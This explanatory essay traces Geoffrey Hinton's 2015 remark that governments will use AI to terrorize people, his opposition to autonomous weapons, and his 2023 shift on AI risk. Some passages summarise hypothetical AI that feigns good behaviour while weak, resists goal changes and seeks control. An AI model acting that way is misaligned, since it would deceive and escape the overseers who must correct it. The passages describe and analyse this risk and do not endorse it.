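# Geoffrey Hinton's 2015 remark that political systems will use AI "to terrorize people"

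## What Hinton said at the Royal Society in 2015

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths (weights) of connections between simple units. In November 2015 the *New Yorker* printed a short conversation in which he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that political systems would use artificial intelligence "to terrorize people", and that he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In May 2023 Hinton left Google to warn about AI, which he now thought could soon surpass people. He had already expected AI to do harm in 2015, so it is not obvious what he had changed his mind about, although critics and admirers called his move a conversion.

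### The two men and the article

In the spring of 2015 Hinton was 67. He had moved from the United States to Canada in the 1980s and worked for the University of Toronto and Google, which had bought his small company two years before. For much of his career most AI researchers had thought neural networks were a dead end. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, had quickly changed their minds. A network from Hinton's group won the 2012 ImageNet photo-recognition contest with an error rate of 16 per cent, about ten points lower than any rival's. By 2015 Google, Microsoft and Baidu had cut the rate to below 5 per cent, roughly the human level, according to the Royal Society's December 2015 conference report, *Machine learning*.

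Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and studied threats to humanity's survival. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He argued that a machine as able as its designers could improve its own design, so it might go quickly from human level to far beyond it. A very capable machine could still have a senseless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources, keep itself running and stop people from altering the goal. Such a system might behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong. People therefore need to work out how to control a superintelligence before anyone builds one, which Bostrom called the control problem.

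Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*. In *A Difficult Topic* (2015), Bostrom complained that many senior intellectuals did not know the recent thinking on superintelligence and that people kept bringing up science fiction.

Raffi Khatchadourian's article "The Doomsday Invention" is a long profile of Bostrom. Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, recommended it to readers of the Future of Life Institute for its background on Bostrom and on the risks and opportunities of AI. Bostrom was on the institute's scientific advisory board. Hinton appears in the article only in one short scene at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences.

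According to the Royal Society's event page, *Machine learning* (2015), the meeting ran from 08:30 to 18:00 on 22 May 2015. More than 150 people from industry, universities, government and the media attended. Hinton gave the keynote, and the talks covered software, hardware, applications and social effects. Bostrom sat on a panel about long-term impacts with Malcolm Grant, the chair of NHS England, and Nick Jennings, the British government's chief scientific adviser on national security.

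The mood was mostly cheerful. Judging by the talks, Wendy Grossman, who wrote about the day in Pelican Crossing's *The end* (2015), thought Bostrom was the only speaker who seemed worried that superintelligent machines might run things to suit themselves. Hinton's talk was about how neural networks learn, translate and caption photographs, and the Royal Society's summary of it doesn't mention surveillance or losing control of machines. He made his gloomier remarks in conversation at the end of the day, so readers who see them loosely quoted as "from the Royal Society" can easily mistake them for part of the keynote.

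### The conversation

Near the end of the conference, Khatchadourian saw Hinton talking with Bostrom in a crowd of researchers. New Savanna's *Horikoshi among us today* (2015), a blog post from the week the article appeared, reproduces most of what followed.

Hinton did not expect AI for decades, saying it would come "No sooner than 2070." He must have meant a machine that matches people at all kinds of tasks, since every new phone could already recognise speech. This was a late estimate. Bostrom and his colleagues had surveyed leading AI experts, half of whom thought human-level machine intelligence could arrive by 2050.

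"I am in the camp that is hopeless," Hinton went on. Because he had just given a date, he could have meant that he had no hope of AI arriving soon. But earlier that day, in Khatchadourian's account, Bostrom had used "hopeless" to describe people who think that nobody can control a superintelligent AI. If Hinton meant that, he was telling Bostrom that the control problem has no solution. Bostrom did not assume this, and asked whether he meant that AI would not be "a cause for good".

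Hinton gave a different answer: "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people." He was describing AI as a tool that people would use to do harm. He said "will" rather than "might", and he did not limit the forecast to dictatorships.

Khatchadourian added, paraphrasing Hinton, that he believed agencies like the N.S.A. were already trying to abuse similar technology. The National Security Agency intercepts communications for the United States, so Hinton's example of a political system abusing technology was a current one from a democracy. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, and two weeks before the London meeting an American appeals court had ruled that its bulk collection of phone records went beyond what Congress had authorised.

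Bostrom asked Hinton why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could offer "the usual arguments", but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He didn't spell out the usual arguments, but everyone in the room had heard at least one that day. In their foreword to the conference report, the organisers listed better medical diagnosis first among the near-term benefits.

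Hinton gave curiosity as his whole explanation for continuing work that he expected governments to abuse. He did not defend this motive, or claim that the good would outweigh the harm or that someone else would do the work if he stopped. In his keynote earlier that day, he had praised curiosity as part of an argument about how to fund science. He told an audience that included policymakers that what had mattered for deep learning was "curiosity driven research", and that government funding for translational research, the kind meant to turn science into products, had if anything slowed the field down.

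Khatchadourian then asked whether anyone could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond to it, but there was otherwise "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. The baby's control depends on the mother's disposition, not on its own intelligence, and Hinton did not suggest in 2015 that anybody could build such a disposition into a machine.

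### State misuse and loss of control

Hinton had voiced two separate worries within a few minutes. One was state misuse, where governments watch, coerce or harm people with AI that works as intended. The other was loss of control, where AI systems pursue goals that humans did not choose and humans can no longer stop them.

State misuse and loss of control are nearly opposite problems. A secret police force wants software that does what its officers tell it, whereas the machine in Bostrom's book is dangerous because it does not do what it is told. A complete solution to the control problem would not prevent state misuse, and might make it worse by giving governments more dependable tools. The problems also differ in timing. By Hinton's account, the N.S.A. was already at work in 2015, while loss of control requires a machine that can outmatch people, which he did not expect before 2070.

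In the printed passage, "hopeless" could refer to either worry. Perhaps Hinton meant it in Bostrom's sense, then turned to politics because Bostrom asked about "a cause for good". Or perhaps he had governments in mind from the start and spoke about control only because a reporter asked. His reply about the child and its parents is plainly pessimistic about control, which doesn't fit the idea that he feared only governments in 2015. But the passage doesn't show that he shared Bostrom's sense of urgency. It seems telling, though hardly conclusive, that Hinton thought of governments when Bostrom asked in general terms whether AI would do good.

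### Whose word was "sweet"?

"The prospect of discovery is too sweet" is Hinton's own sentence, though people often say he was quoting J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Khatchadourian heard in it "an echo of Oppenheimer" and supplied the physicist's words himself. Hinton never mentions Oppenheimer in the conversation as printed.

The two were conflated almost at once. New Savanna quoted the passage and then asked whether Horikoshi, the Japanese aircraft designer, had found building planes "technically sweet", which is Oppenheimer's phrase. Hinton may well have had it in mind, since the *New York Times* reported in 2023 that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked about the dangers of his work. The *New Yorker* scene does not establish whether he did.

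Oppenheimer made the statement in April 1954, while an Atomic Energy Commission board was deciding whether he should keep his security clearance. One of the charges concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build one, partly on moral grounds and partly because the existing design looked unlikely to work. Early in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and opposition among the scientists weakened.

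Oppenheimer was explaining this shift when he told the board that people who come across something "technically sweet" will "go ahead and do it". He said people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success, as had happened with the atomic bomb. He also doubted that his committee's report would have had the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew by 1951. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* recounts that the Government Printing Office published a redacted transcript in 1954, which became a bestseller. The Department of Energy later released the full text. Khatchadourian wrote that Oppenheimer made the "technically sweet" remark "of the bomb", which is slightly imprecise, because Oppenheimer was discussing the hydrogen bomb and cited the atomic bomb as an earlier example.

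Hinton's remark differs slightly from Oppenheimer's. Oppenheimer was describing, with hindsight, how scientists in general behave, and he said they argue about the consequences late. Hinton was talking about his own work while he was still doing it, and his admission is starker because he had already considered the consequences and had just told Bostrom that he expected them to be bad.

### The *Guardian* interview and the two dates

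Hinton had raised the N.S.A. with another reporter just before the meeting. In an interview the *Guardian* published on 21 May 2015, he played down the entrepreneur Elon Musk's warnings that AI threatened human existence. He was more afraid of the agency's surveillance, which had already happened. He feared that his work improving the technology would help the N.S.A. misuse it, and this worried him more than killer robots did.

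Hinton told two reporters much the same thing within about two days, so the line about terrorizing people was probably not just dark humour at the end of a long conference. The *Guardian* version is more personal, because in it his own success adds to the harm.

Hinton's remarks about superintelligence are in some tension. He dismissed Musk's fears in the *Guardian*, then told Khatchadourian a day later that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The timeline resolves most of this tension, because a danger at least 55 years off can be real and still rank well below one that has already arrived. Hinton was ranking dangers in the *Guardian*, which need not mean he thought a superintelligence would be easy to control.

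Hinton's timelines also appear to conflict. Android Authority (2015), relaying the interview on the day of the meeting, reported his view that AI systems could have a human-like "common sense" within a decade, or by about 2025, yet that evening he said 2070. The difference comes from what he meant by common sense, which depends on an idea he called "thought vectors".

With Google, Hinton had developed a method that used two networks to translate English into French. The first network reads an English sentence one word at a time and produces a vector, a list of numbers that represents the thought in the sentence. The second starts from that vector and produces French, using probabilities to choose among possible words. Both networks begin with random weights, and backpropagation trains them together by working backwards from each error to correct the weights. On a medium-sized set of texts,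 the new method did about as well as the established one, which relied on statistics from a huge store of human translations, and the new method was improving much faster.

Hinton wanted to go from single sentences to reasoning. BigDATAwire's *Can Thought Vectors Deliver Human-Level Reasoning?* (2019) quotes a passage of his talk in which he supposed that a vector can capture what a sentence means. A document then becomes a sequence of vectors, and a network could learn why one tends to lead to the next. He called this "natural reasoning". This ability is real but limited, closer to following a text and seeing what plausibly comes next than to doing everything a person can do.

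In the keynote, Hinton said the technique would rapidly change how well machines understood documents, but that in terms of resources the field was still "a few orders of magnitude" short of human-level understanding. If "a few" means three, the shortfall is a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings. At one doubling every two years, the traditional pace for computer chips, closing it would take about twenty years, until around 2035.

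Computing power alone, then, does not explain a date of 2070. Hinton presumably thought the field also lacked ideas, although he gave Bostrom no reasons in the printed conversation. There is a hint of this in his talk, where he showed a photograph of a toddler asleep with a soft toy. His network had captioned it as a child holding a stuffed animal. The network was good at recognizing objects but weak on the relationships between them. Hinton left open whether it had detected that the child was holding the toy or had only chosen "holding" as the most likely word to come between "child" and "stuffed animal".

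Hinton's timeline suggests that governments could use AI in the way he feared well before it reached human level. An agency that intercepts far more messages than its staff can read has an obvious use for a program that understands documents. By his May 2015 estimates, it could have one by about 2025, some 45 years before the earliest date he gave for human-level AI.

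## What he said and did about state misuse up to 2022

Hinton objected to governments' uses of AI long before he spoke to Bostrom and continued to afterwards, so his remark about terrorizing people was more than a passing joke. He left a job in the United States partly over military funding, signed letters against autonomous weapons and, by his own account, turned down a seat on the board of an intelligence agency. But he did not criticise his own employer in public, and he campaigned almost entirely on weapons, though he told reporters that surveillance worried him more.

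### The move to Canada

In 1987, when Hinton was an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University and much of his funding came from the American military, he decided to emigrate to Canada. Yoshua Bengio, a friend and long-time collaborator, said in The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023) that one of the reasons Hinton gave was an ethical concern about the use of AI in war, and that he "wanted to feel good about the funding he got".

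A 2018 profile in Toronto Life gives more weight to politics in explaining Hinton's move to Canada. Hinton, a socialist, disliked the Reagan administration's interference in Central America. He and his wife Ros were planning to adopt two South American children, and were uneasy about raising them in a country involved in the fighting there. It also bothered him that the Defense Department funded most American AI research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research offered him academic freedom and a decent salary. In 2018, Hinton also told an interviewer that he had moved because Canada had higher taxes.

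All of these accounts date from at least thirty years after the event, and they don't settle how much the military money mattered. The offer might have tempted him anyway. Still, he objected very early. Neural networks in the late 1980s could read handwritten digits and had some success at predicting credit card fraud, so he must have been thinking mostly about what armies might do with AI later.

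The institute then funded a small programme in which Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, another neural network researcher, worked together while most of the field was hostile to their ideas. Hinton put the cost at half a million dollars a year. Deep learning therefore owes much to civilian public money, but this did not keep it from governments. A scientist who refuses military grants can stay out of military projects, but anyone can use the results he publishes. Hinton seems to have accepted this by 2015, when he told the *Guardian* he feared that his own work would help the N.S.A.

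### Letters against autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon chooses its targets and kills them without a person deciding on each attack. A government that deploys one is committing state misuse rather than losing control of AI, because it has chosen to hand over the decision and the weapon is working as intended when it kills the people the government wants dead.

Hinton was one of the first AI experts to support a ban on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for one. In October 2013, seven months after he joined Google, he endorsed an open letter from more than 270 engineers, computer scientists and AI experts. In July 2015 he signed another, which called a military AI arms race "a bad idea" and eventually drew nearly 35,000 signatures. This was two months after his conversation with Bostrom and four months before the *New Yorker* printed his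 remark, so its publication did not prompt him to sign.

In November 2017 Hinton helped to write a letter to Justin Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, which took more effort than adding his name to a list of thousands. *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) asked Trudeau to make Canada the 20th country to take a stand against autonomous weapons. It urged him to announce this at a United Nations meeting in Geneva that month and then work with other states on a treaty, modelled on the Ottawa Treaty against landmines, which a Canadian foreign minister had set in motion in 1996. It argued that autonomous weapons would let armies fight on a larger scale than ever and faster than humans can comprehend, with machines determining who lives and dies.

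More than 650 people added their names. Hinton signed as an engineering fellow at Google and chief scientific adviser to the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre. In a press statement, he said that researchers "need to push for positive applications of technology" by supporting a ban.

In an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of conversations with AI researchers, Hinton explained how he thought a ban could work. He wanted governments to treat weapons that kill "without a person in the loop" the way they treat chemical weapons. He didn't expect a moratorium on the research, since there had never been one on nerve agents, but international mechanisms had stopped countries from using nerve agents widely. This was more hopeful than anything he said to Bostrom in 2015, when he simply predicted that political systems would abuse AI. He thought states could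 restrain one another over at least one kind of abuse.

One weakness of the comparison is that inspectors can look for the chemicals and factories needed to make a nerve agent, while an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software.

### The *Telegraph* interview

Most of Hinton's public effort went into opposing autonomous weapons, which he had ranked in the *Guardian* as a smaller danger than surveillance. A treaty on those weapons would not have restrained the N.S.A. He may have focused on them for practical reasons, since campaigners already had a treaty to ask for and letters ready to sign, and it is harder to say what a ban on surveillance would prohibit.

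In an August 2017 interview with Joe Shute for the *Telegraph*, Hinton again said he feared that governments would use AI to watch civilians. He said he had signed a petition against lethal autonomous weapons and had written to Britain's Ministry of Defence. He also said he had once declined a seat on the board of Canada's counterpart to the N.S.A.

The refusal is probably the best evidence that he meant what he told Bostrom. It involved exactly the kind of agency he complained about, and by turning down the board seat he gave up a chance to learn what the agency was doing and perhaps to influence it. However, the only evidence for the story is Hinton's own account, and the offer is undated, so it is unclear whether he refused before or after 2015.

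### Google and Project Maven

Hinton's job is harder to reconcile with his fears. In 2013 he and two graduate students sold their company, which had no products, to Google for $44 million, after an auction in which Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid. He then split his time equally between Google and the University of Toronto. Within months of the sale, newspapers working from Snowden's documents reported that the N.S.A. was obtaining Google users' data through legal orders and had also tapped the links between the company's data centres. Nothing suggests that Hinton worked for the agency. But he knew enough about it to be afraid of it, and he was improving machine learning at a company whose data it was collecting.

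In 2018, Hinton's employer, Google, was supplying AI to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter of complaint. Hinton also objected, but he neither signed the letter nor joined the protests. According to The Irish Times, he spoke privately to Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder. Brin was "a bit upset about it too", Hinton said in an interview at the time, "and so they're not pursuing it".

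In June 2018 Google announced that it would not seek to renew the contract, and less than a week later it published AI principles. According to the Center for Public Integrity, these ruled out using AI for weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people.

Hinton's "so" makes it sound as if Brin's feelings decided the matter. The evidence for that is very thin: one remark by Hinton about a private conversation. The protest by thousands of employees explains the outcome at least as well, and by Hinton's account Brin was already unhappy. It is also hard to say whether talking to Brin was a better method than signing the letter. As a vice-president, Hinton could talk to a founder, which most of the signatories could not do. But he was the best-known AI researcher in the company, so his signature would have made the protest harder to dismiss, and it might have given cover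 to junior colleagues who were risking more than he was.

People who knew him put his silence down to loyalty. On principle he never aired complaints about the company in public, ethical or otherwise, and critics later faulted him for staying silent about Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020. His silence therefore doesn't show that he approved of what Google did. He would not publicly tell Google not to sell AI to a government, though a few months before the Maven protests he had used his Google title to sign a letter telling a prime minister what governments should not do with AI.

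The outcome did not last, either. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 Google had a new AI deal with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that the company could not veto how the government used its systems.

### What he told Ford about the future

Hinton's interview with Ford also gives his fullest account of loss of control before he changed his mind. He did not see it as pressing. He named two threats to humanity's existence that he considered much bigger than AI: global nuclear war, and a disgruntled graduate student in a molecular biology lab making a virus that is extremely contagious and lethal and takes a very long time to show symptoms. "I think that's what people should be worried about, not ultra-intelligent systems," he said.

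Ford asked Hinton several times when human-level AI would arrive. Hinton resisted the question because he did not expect a single general-purpose machine like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. He thought neural networks would become far better than people at some tasks, such as interpreting medical images, while staying much worse at others, and that reasoning would come late. He also expected advanced AI to consist of communities of systems that share what they learn, because no single system could take in enough data.

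Ford then proposed as a test a machine that could hold a wide-ranging, two-hour conversation as well as a human. Hinton thought there was a reasonable probability of this happening in 10 to 100 years, or between 2028 and 2118. He saw a very small chance of it happening before the end of the next decade.

In 2015 he had told Bostrom "No sooner than 2070", and the new range starts 42 years earlier. He may have been shortening his timeline, but good conversation is an easier target than matching people at everything, and he still thought general reasoning was "quite a long time" away. The more obvious difference is that he was less sure, and he came close to admitting that he did not know by giving a range of 10 to 100 years.

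His comments on politics were much like those he had made at the Royal Society. When Ford asked about an AI arms race, Hinton said that Britain and then America had behaved badly as the dominant nation, and that he did not expect China to do better. But he thought countries "would be crazy not to try and keep up" with the technology, and he favoured heavy government investment in it. He also wanted "lots of regulation", but said he was no expert on it and had little to offer.

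When Ford asked him directly about privacy, he talked about the manipulation of voters and said that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used data from Facebook, had done a lot of damage. He did not bring up surveillance, although he had ranked the N.S.A. above killer robots three years earlier and had raised surveillance with the *Telegraph* a year earlier. One answer in a long interview doesn't prove that he had stopped worrying about surveillance, but it suggests that his examples of political abuse followed the news, from Snowden in 2015 to Cambridge Analytica in 2018, while his underlying distrust stayed the same.

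Hinton told Ford that whether AI's rewards outweigh its downsides is "an issue of social systems, not with the technology". This fits the phrase "political systems" in the 2015 exchange, and it may help explain why he continued his work while expecting terrible uses of it. If bad governments are the problem, the remedy is better governments, and a scientist doesn't help bring those about by stopping research. This argument omits the fact that technology changes what a bad government has the means to do.

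There is little record of what Hinton said or did about state misuse after 2018, during his last years at Google, so it is hard to tell whether his views changed.

### How the 2015 lines stayed in circulation

Meanwhile Hinton's remarks to Bostrom had reached a much larger public through his Wikipedia biography. Its footnote to the *New Yorker* article has an access date of 30 January 2018, so the lines were probably there by then. In a copy of the biography from around the start of 2019, they appear in a section called "Views", where the sentence "He believes political systems will use AI to 'terrorize people'" comes between mentions of his move to Canada and his petitioning against autonomous weapons. An editor had marked the sentence "citation needed", although the footnote at the end of the same paragraph cites the article that contains the quotation.

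The entry leaves out Bostrom, the N.S.A. and the Royal Society, and it reorders the conversation. It puts the comparison between less and more intelligent things first, in a sentence about existential risk, and then has Hinton explain why he continues "despite his grave concerns". In the conversation, Bostrom's question followed Hinton's forecast about political systems, but anyone reading the entry would assume that the grave concerns were about superintelligence.

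By late 2026 editors had removed the "terrorize people" and "too sweet" lines from the article, though it still mentions Hinton's objection to military funding and his 2017 call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

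## The 2023 resignation and the old remarks

Hinton resigned from Google in April 2023 and announced it in a *New York Times* interview published on 1 May. Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, reported that a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work, though he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He no longer thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". He also found it hard to see how anyone could keep "bad actors" from using AI for bad things.

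Metz ended the article by noting that Hinton used to answer questions about the dangers of his work with Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark. "He does not say that anymore," Metz wrote. Hinton does not renounce the idea anywhere in the article, and he may have dropped the line simply because he had stopped doing the research he had used it to explain.

Hinton wrote on Twitter the same day that Metz had wrongly implied in the article that he left in order to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted very responsibly. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, also reported his view that the company had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine and Google had to race to respond. He blamed competition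 for the danger and thought competition between countries would have the same effect.

### What changed his mind

In his last years at Google, Hinton was trying to make AI use less energy. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, whereas by one estimate ChatGPT used a gigawatt-hour of electricity a day. He wanted to run neural networks on low-power analog hardware that worked more like a brain, which required new learning methods. His methods did well on small networks but fell behind backpropagation as the networks grew. At first he assumed that his algorithms were bad, but then it occurred to him that digital systems might be better at learning than brains.

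Hinton had believed for about fifty years that the brain would stay ahead of AI for the foreseeable future, but he said in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023) that he had "suddenly decided" he was wrong.

His main reason was that digital networks can share what they learn. Suppose a company runs a thousand identical copies of a network and gives each copy a different batch of text. Each copy uses backpropagation to calculate its gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and amount by which each weight should change to reduce the copy's errors. The computers then average the gradients and change the weights of every copy in the same way:

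new weights = old weights − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

g₁ to gₙ are the gradients from the n copies, and the step size is a small number such as 0.001. Since every copy gets the same change, the copies stay identical and can go on to the next batch. Each copy has now learned a little from a thousand batches after processing only one.

People can't do this because no two brains are wired the same way, and the connection strengths from one would be useless in another. A teacher has to put what she knows into sentences, and the student has to adjust his own connections until he understands them. Speech carries a few bytes per second, while copies of a network can exchange gigabytes, roughly a billion times as much.

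Hinton has compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*). According to R&D World, he has also asked an audience to imagine that each of them took a course in a different subject and "we could average the gradients", so that everyone in the room would know everything that anyone had learned. His brain-like systems couldn't share knowledge this way and had to pass it on slowly, as a human teacher does.

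Hinton's second reason was the amount of knowledge GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, contained for its size. It had perhaps one trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a brain, yet he estimated that it contained a thousand times as much knowledge as any person has. This was partly because it was trained on far more text than a person reads, but he suspected that backpropagation was also better than whatever the brain uses at packing knowledge into few connections.

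ChatGPT also astonished Hinton in a more ordinary way, by explaining a joke he had made. Rothman (2023) reports in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* that Hinton turned down a Fox News interview request with the line "Fox News is an oxy moron" and then asked ChatGPT to explain it. ChatGPT replied that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it suggested a comparison with the addictive drug OxyContin.

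Engineers had trained large networks by averaging gradients for years before 2023, but the conclusion Hinton drew from comparing this method with the brain was new. His argument is a reason to expect machines to overtake people soon, at least in how much they know, but not a reason to think they would then seize power.

For that, Hinton relied on another argument, which he gave at a conference two days after the *Times* article. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton expected someone to let AI systems set their own subgoals. He thought the systems would quickly find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", since control helps with nearly any other goal. Bostrom had made essentially this argument in *Superintelligence* nine years earlier.

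### 2015 and 2023 side by side

| | 2015 | 2023 | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | "No sooner than 2070" | 20 years or less, possibly five | Yes, by decades |
| Control | "Not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones | "Hopeless" if the machines want control | Hardly |
| State misuse | Political systems will terrorize people; the N.S.A. is already trying | Leaders like Putin will use AI to win wars and manipulate voters | Only the examples |
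| Reason for the research | Discovery is "too sweet" | "The normal excuse" for past work | Yes |

Hinton's timeline changed the most, though perhaps less suddenly than he remembered. In March 2023, in a CBS interview transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. In May he told the *Times* that his old estimate had been 30 to 50 years or more. Both ranges start well below the 55-year minimum he had given Bostrom. He may have remembered his old estimate imprecisely, or it may have already shortened somewhat before ChatGPT existed. The much wider range he gave Ford in 2018, though for an easier target, fits the second explanation a little better.

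Hinton used the word "hopeless" about control again in 2023, telling *Toronto Life* that people would have no chance of keeping control if AI systems wanted it. That year he also told the *Guardian* that he knew of no examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He had given Khatchadourian the same answer in 2015, but had also mentioned a baby and its mother.

People who describe a conversion tend to miss that Hinton had already accepted the pessimistic view of control by 2015. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who advises DeepMind, called Hinton's warning a "thunderclap" and said that one rarely sees someone "changing sides". Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, contrasts the ebullient researcher he met that year with the "somber sage" of today, and writes that the implications of the technology took decades to hit Hinton with full force.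 The phrase "with full force" makes this defensible, because in 2015 Hinton had not yet accepted that the problem was urgent, which is a large difference for a public campaigner.

His views on state misuse changed least. "One of the main issues," he told CBS in 2023, "is the political systems we have", much as he had told Bostrom. He added that he was not confident President Putin would use AI to help people. In May, Business Insider reported, he named "bad actors like Putin or DeSantis", the latter being the governor of Florida. He no longer cited the N.S.A. as an example, but he had not warmed to intelligence agencies. Rothman reports that Hinton once answered a long note from a Canadian intelligence agency with "Snowden is my hero".

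"Bad actors" suggests a smaller problem than "political systems". Voters can remove a bad governor, but the agency Hinton pointed to in 2015 continued its surveillance no matter who was in office. The CBS interview suggests that he still held the broader view and was using a more convenient phrase.

The last row is the oddest because Hinton replaced a candid but discreditable explanation with a respectable one that he himself called an excuse. This "normal excuse" of 2023 was presumably one of "the usual arguments" he had dismissed in 2015.

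### Who has quoted the 2015 lines since

Few people have used the old conversation against him. On LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI, the thread *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* began within days of the announcement. One commenter mildly criticized his earlier attitude, linking the 2015 *New Yorker* article and adding, "Hinton seems to be more responsible now!" The opening post noted that he had already seemed to consider AI potentially dangerous.

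The most prominent later retelling of the exchange is in Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. According to a review in The Wire, *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know*, the exchange gives Mallaby a question that runs through the book, and Oppenheimer's phrase keeps returning "like a reproach". The reproach is meant for Hassabis, who knows the dangers and builds AI anyway. Hinton comes off rather well, and the reviewer finds his answer disarmingly honest.

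The review also garbles the conversation slightly. In its version, Hinton says that discovery is "simply too sweet" and believes that AI will be "weaponised against ordinary people". It omits his reference to political systems, so a reader can't tell who would weaponise AI.

The lack of hostile uses is a bit surprising, since the quotation would serve a critic very well. One likely reason is that Metz's closing lines offered a shorter version of the same admission, with a more famous name attached and a happy ending.

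### Did he know and go on anyway?

A critic could still use the 2015 remarks to make the serious accusation that Hinton expected AI to do great harm, admitted he kept working on it because discovery was sweet, and warned the public only when his career was over.

The best reply is that only Hinton's timeline changed. A person can reasonably leave a danger for later if it seems at least 55 years away, but should put everything else aside on learning that it may be five or twenty years away. On this view, he behaved consistently, and new evidence explains the difference between 2015 and 2023.

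This is a fairly good defence on loss of control, but it has two weaknesses. Bostrom had argued that the control problem might take a very long time to solve, in which case 55 years is no reason to relax. Hinton was also too sure of his date, since half of the experts in Bostrom's survey thought human-level AI could come two decades earlier. He could be overconfident in predicting rapid progress, too. Commenters in the LessWrong thread recalled that in 2016 he advised people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2023 radiologists were as busy as ever. Still, most AI researchers in 2015 gave the control problem no more attention than Hinton did, and hardly any of them would have conceded as much to Bostrom.

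The reply does not address state misuse, which Hinton believed had already begun. Bostrom was responding to this worry when he asked Hinton why he was doing the research. Saying that superintelligence is far off is not an answer to that worry, and Hinton did not offer one.

One LessWrong commenter wrote that Hinton is one of the few people who "definitely does not get to say" that someone else would have done it if he hadn't. The argument is convincing for the early decades of his research. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton recalled that when he was a student there in the 1970s, nearly everybody told him neural networks were a waste of time, and that he kept asking his supervisor for another six months. Without people that stubborn, deep learning might have come much later.

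By 2015, though, the excuse had become much stronger. Google, Microsoft and Baidu all had large teams, and if Hinton, then 67, had quit, it would have made no noticeable difference to the N.S.A. So the excuse holds up best for the years when he was voicing his fears about surveillance. It is weakest for the earlier years, when his work mattered most but produced little that a spy agency could use.

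The charge is therefore partly right, because Hinton expected states to misuse AI, believed they had already begun, and continued his work. But he had spoken openly about the danger in interviews and in his letters against autonomous weapons. His fault, if it is one, was to keep improving a technology while warning that governments would abuse it. In 2015 the only justification he gave for that was his own curiosity.

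### The critics of 2023

Most of Hinton's critics in 2023 had complaints that did not depend on his 2015 remarks. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and Margaret Mitchell, who had helped to lead Google's AI ethics team, criticised his silence when the company dismissed their colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020. Safiya Noble, a scholar of bias in search engines, objected to the money he had made from AI. Whittaker and Mitchell's complaint is in some ways harder to answer than one based on an old quotation, because Hinton's support might have helped Gebru. His praise for Google's conduct as responsible is unlikely to have improved their opinion of him.

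In a broader criticism the week of the announcement, the technology critic Paris Marx wrote that Hinton sees the threat of AI as lying in the future, and that his fantasy of superintelligent machines distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Marx's examples were employers' power over workers, the treatment of marginalised communities, and the environment. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, reported a similar complaint that Hinton was "skipping over" present harms.

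The 2015 conversation is awkward for Marx because Hinton was then making something like Marx's own argument. He put government surveillance, a present harm, ahead of superintelligence.

Hinton's 2015 remarks don't fully clear him. Government surveillance is only one present harm, and he did not mention discrimination or working conditions. By 2023 his emphasis had shifted. When CNN asked him that May about such concerns, he said they weren't "as existentially serious" as his own. Marx is right that this puts them second, but wrong to suggest that Hinton cared only about an imagined future. In the same weeks Hinton was talking about Putin, and at the conference Brown covered he said that "robot soldiers" made it harder to keep AI beneficial.

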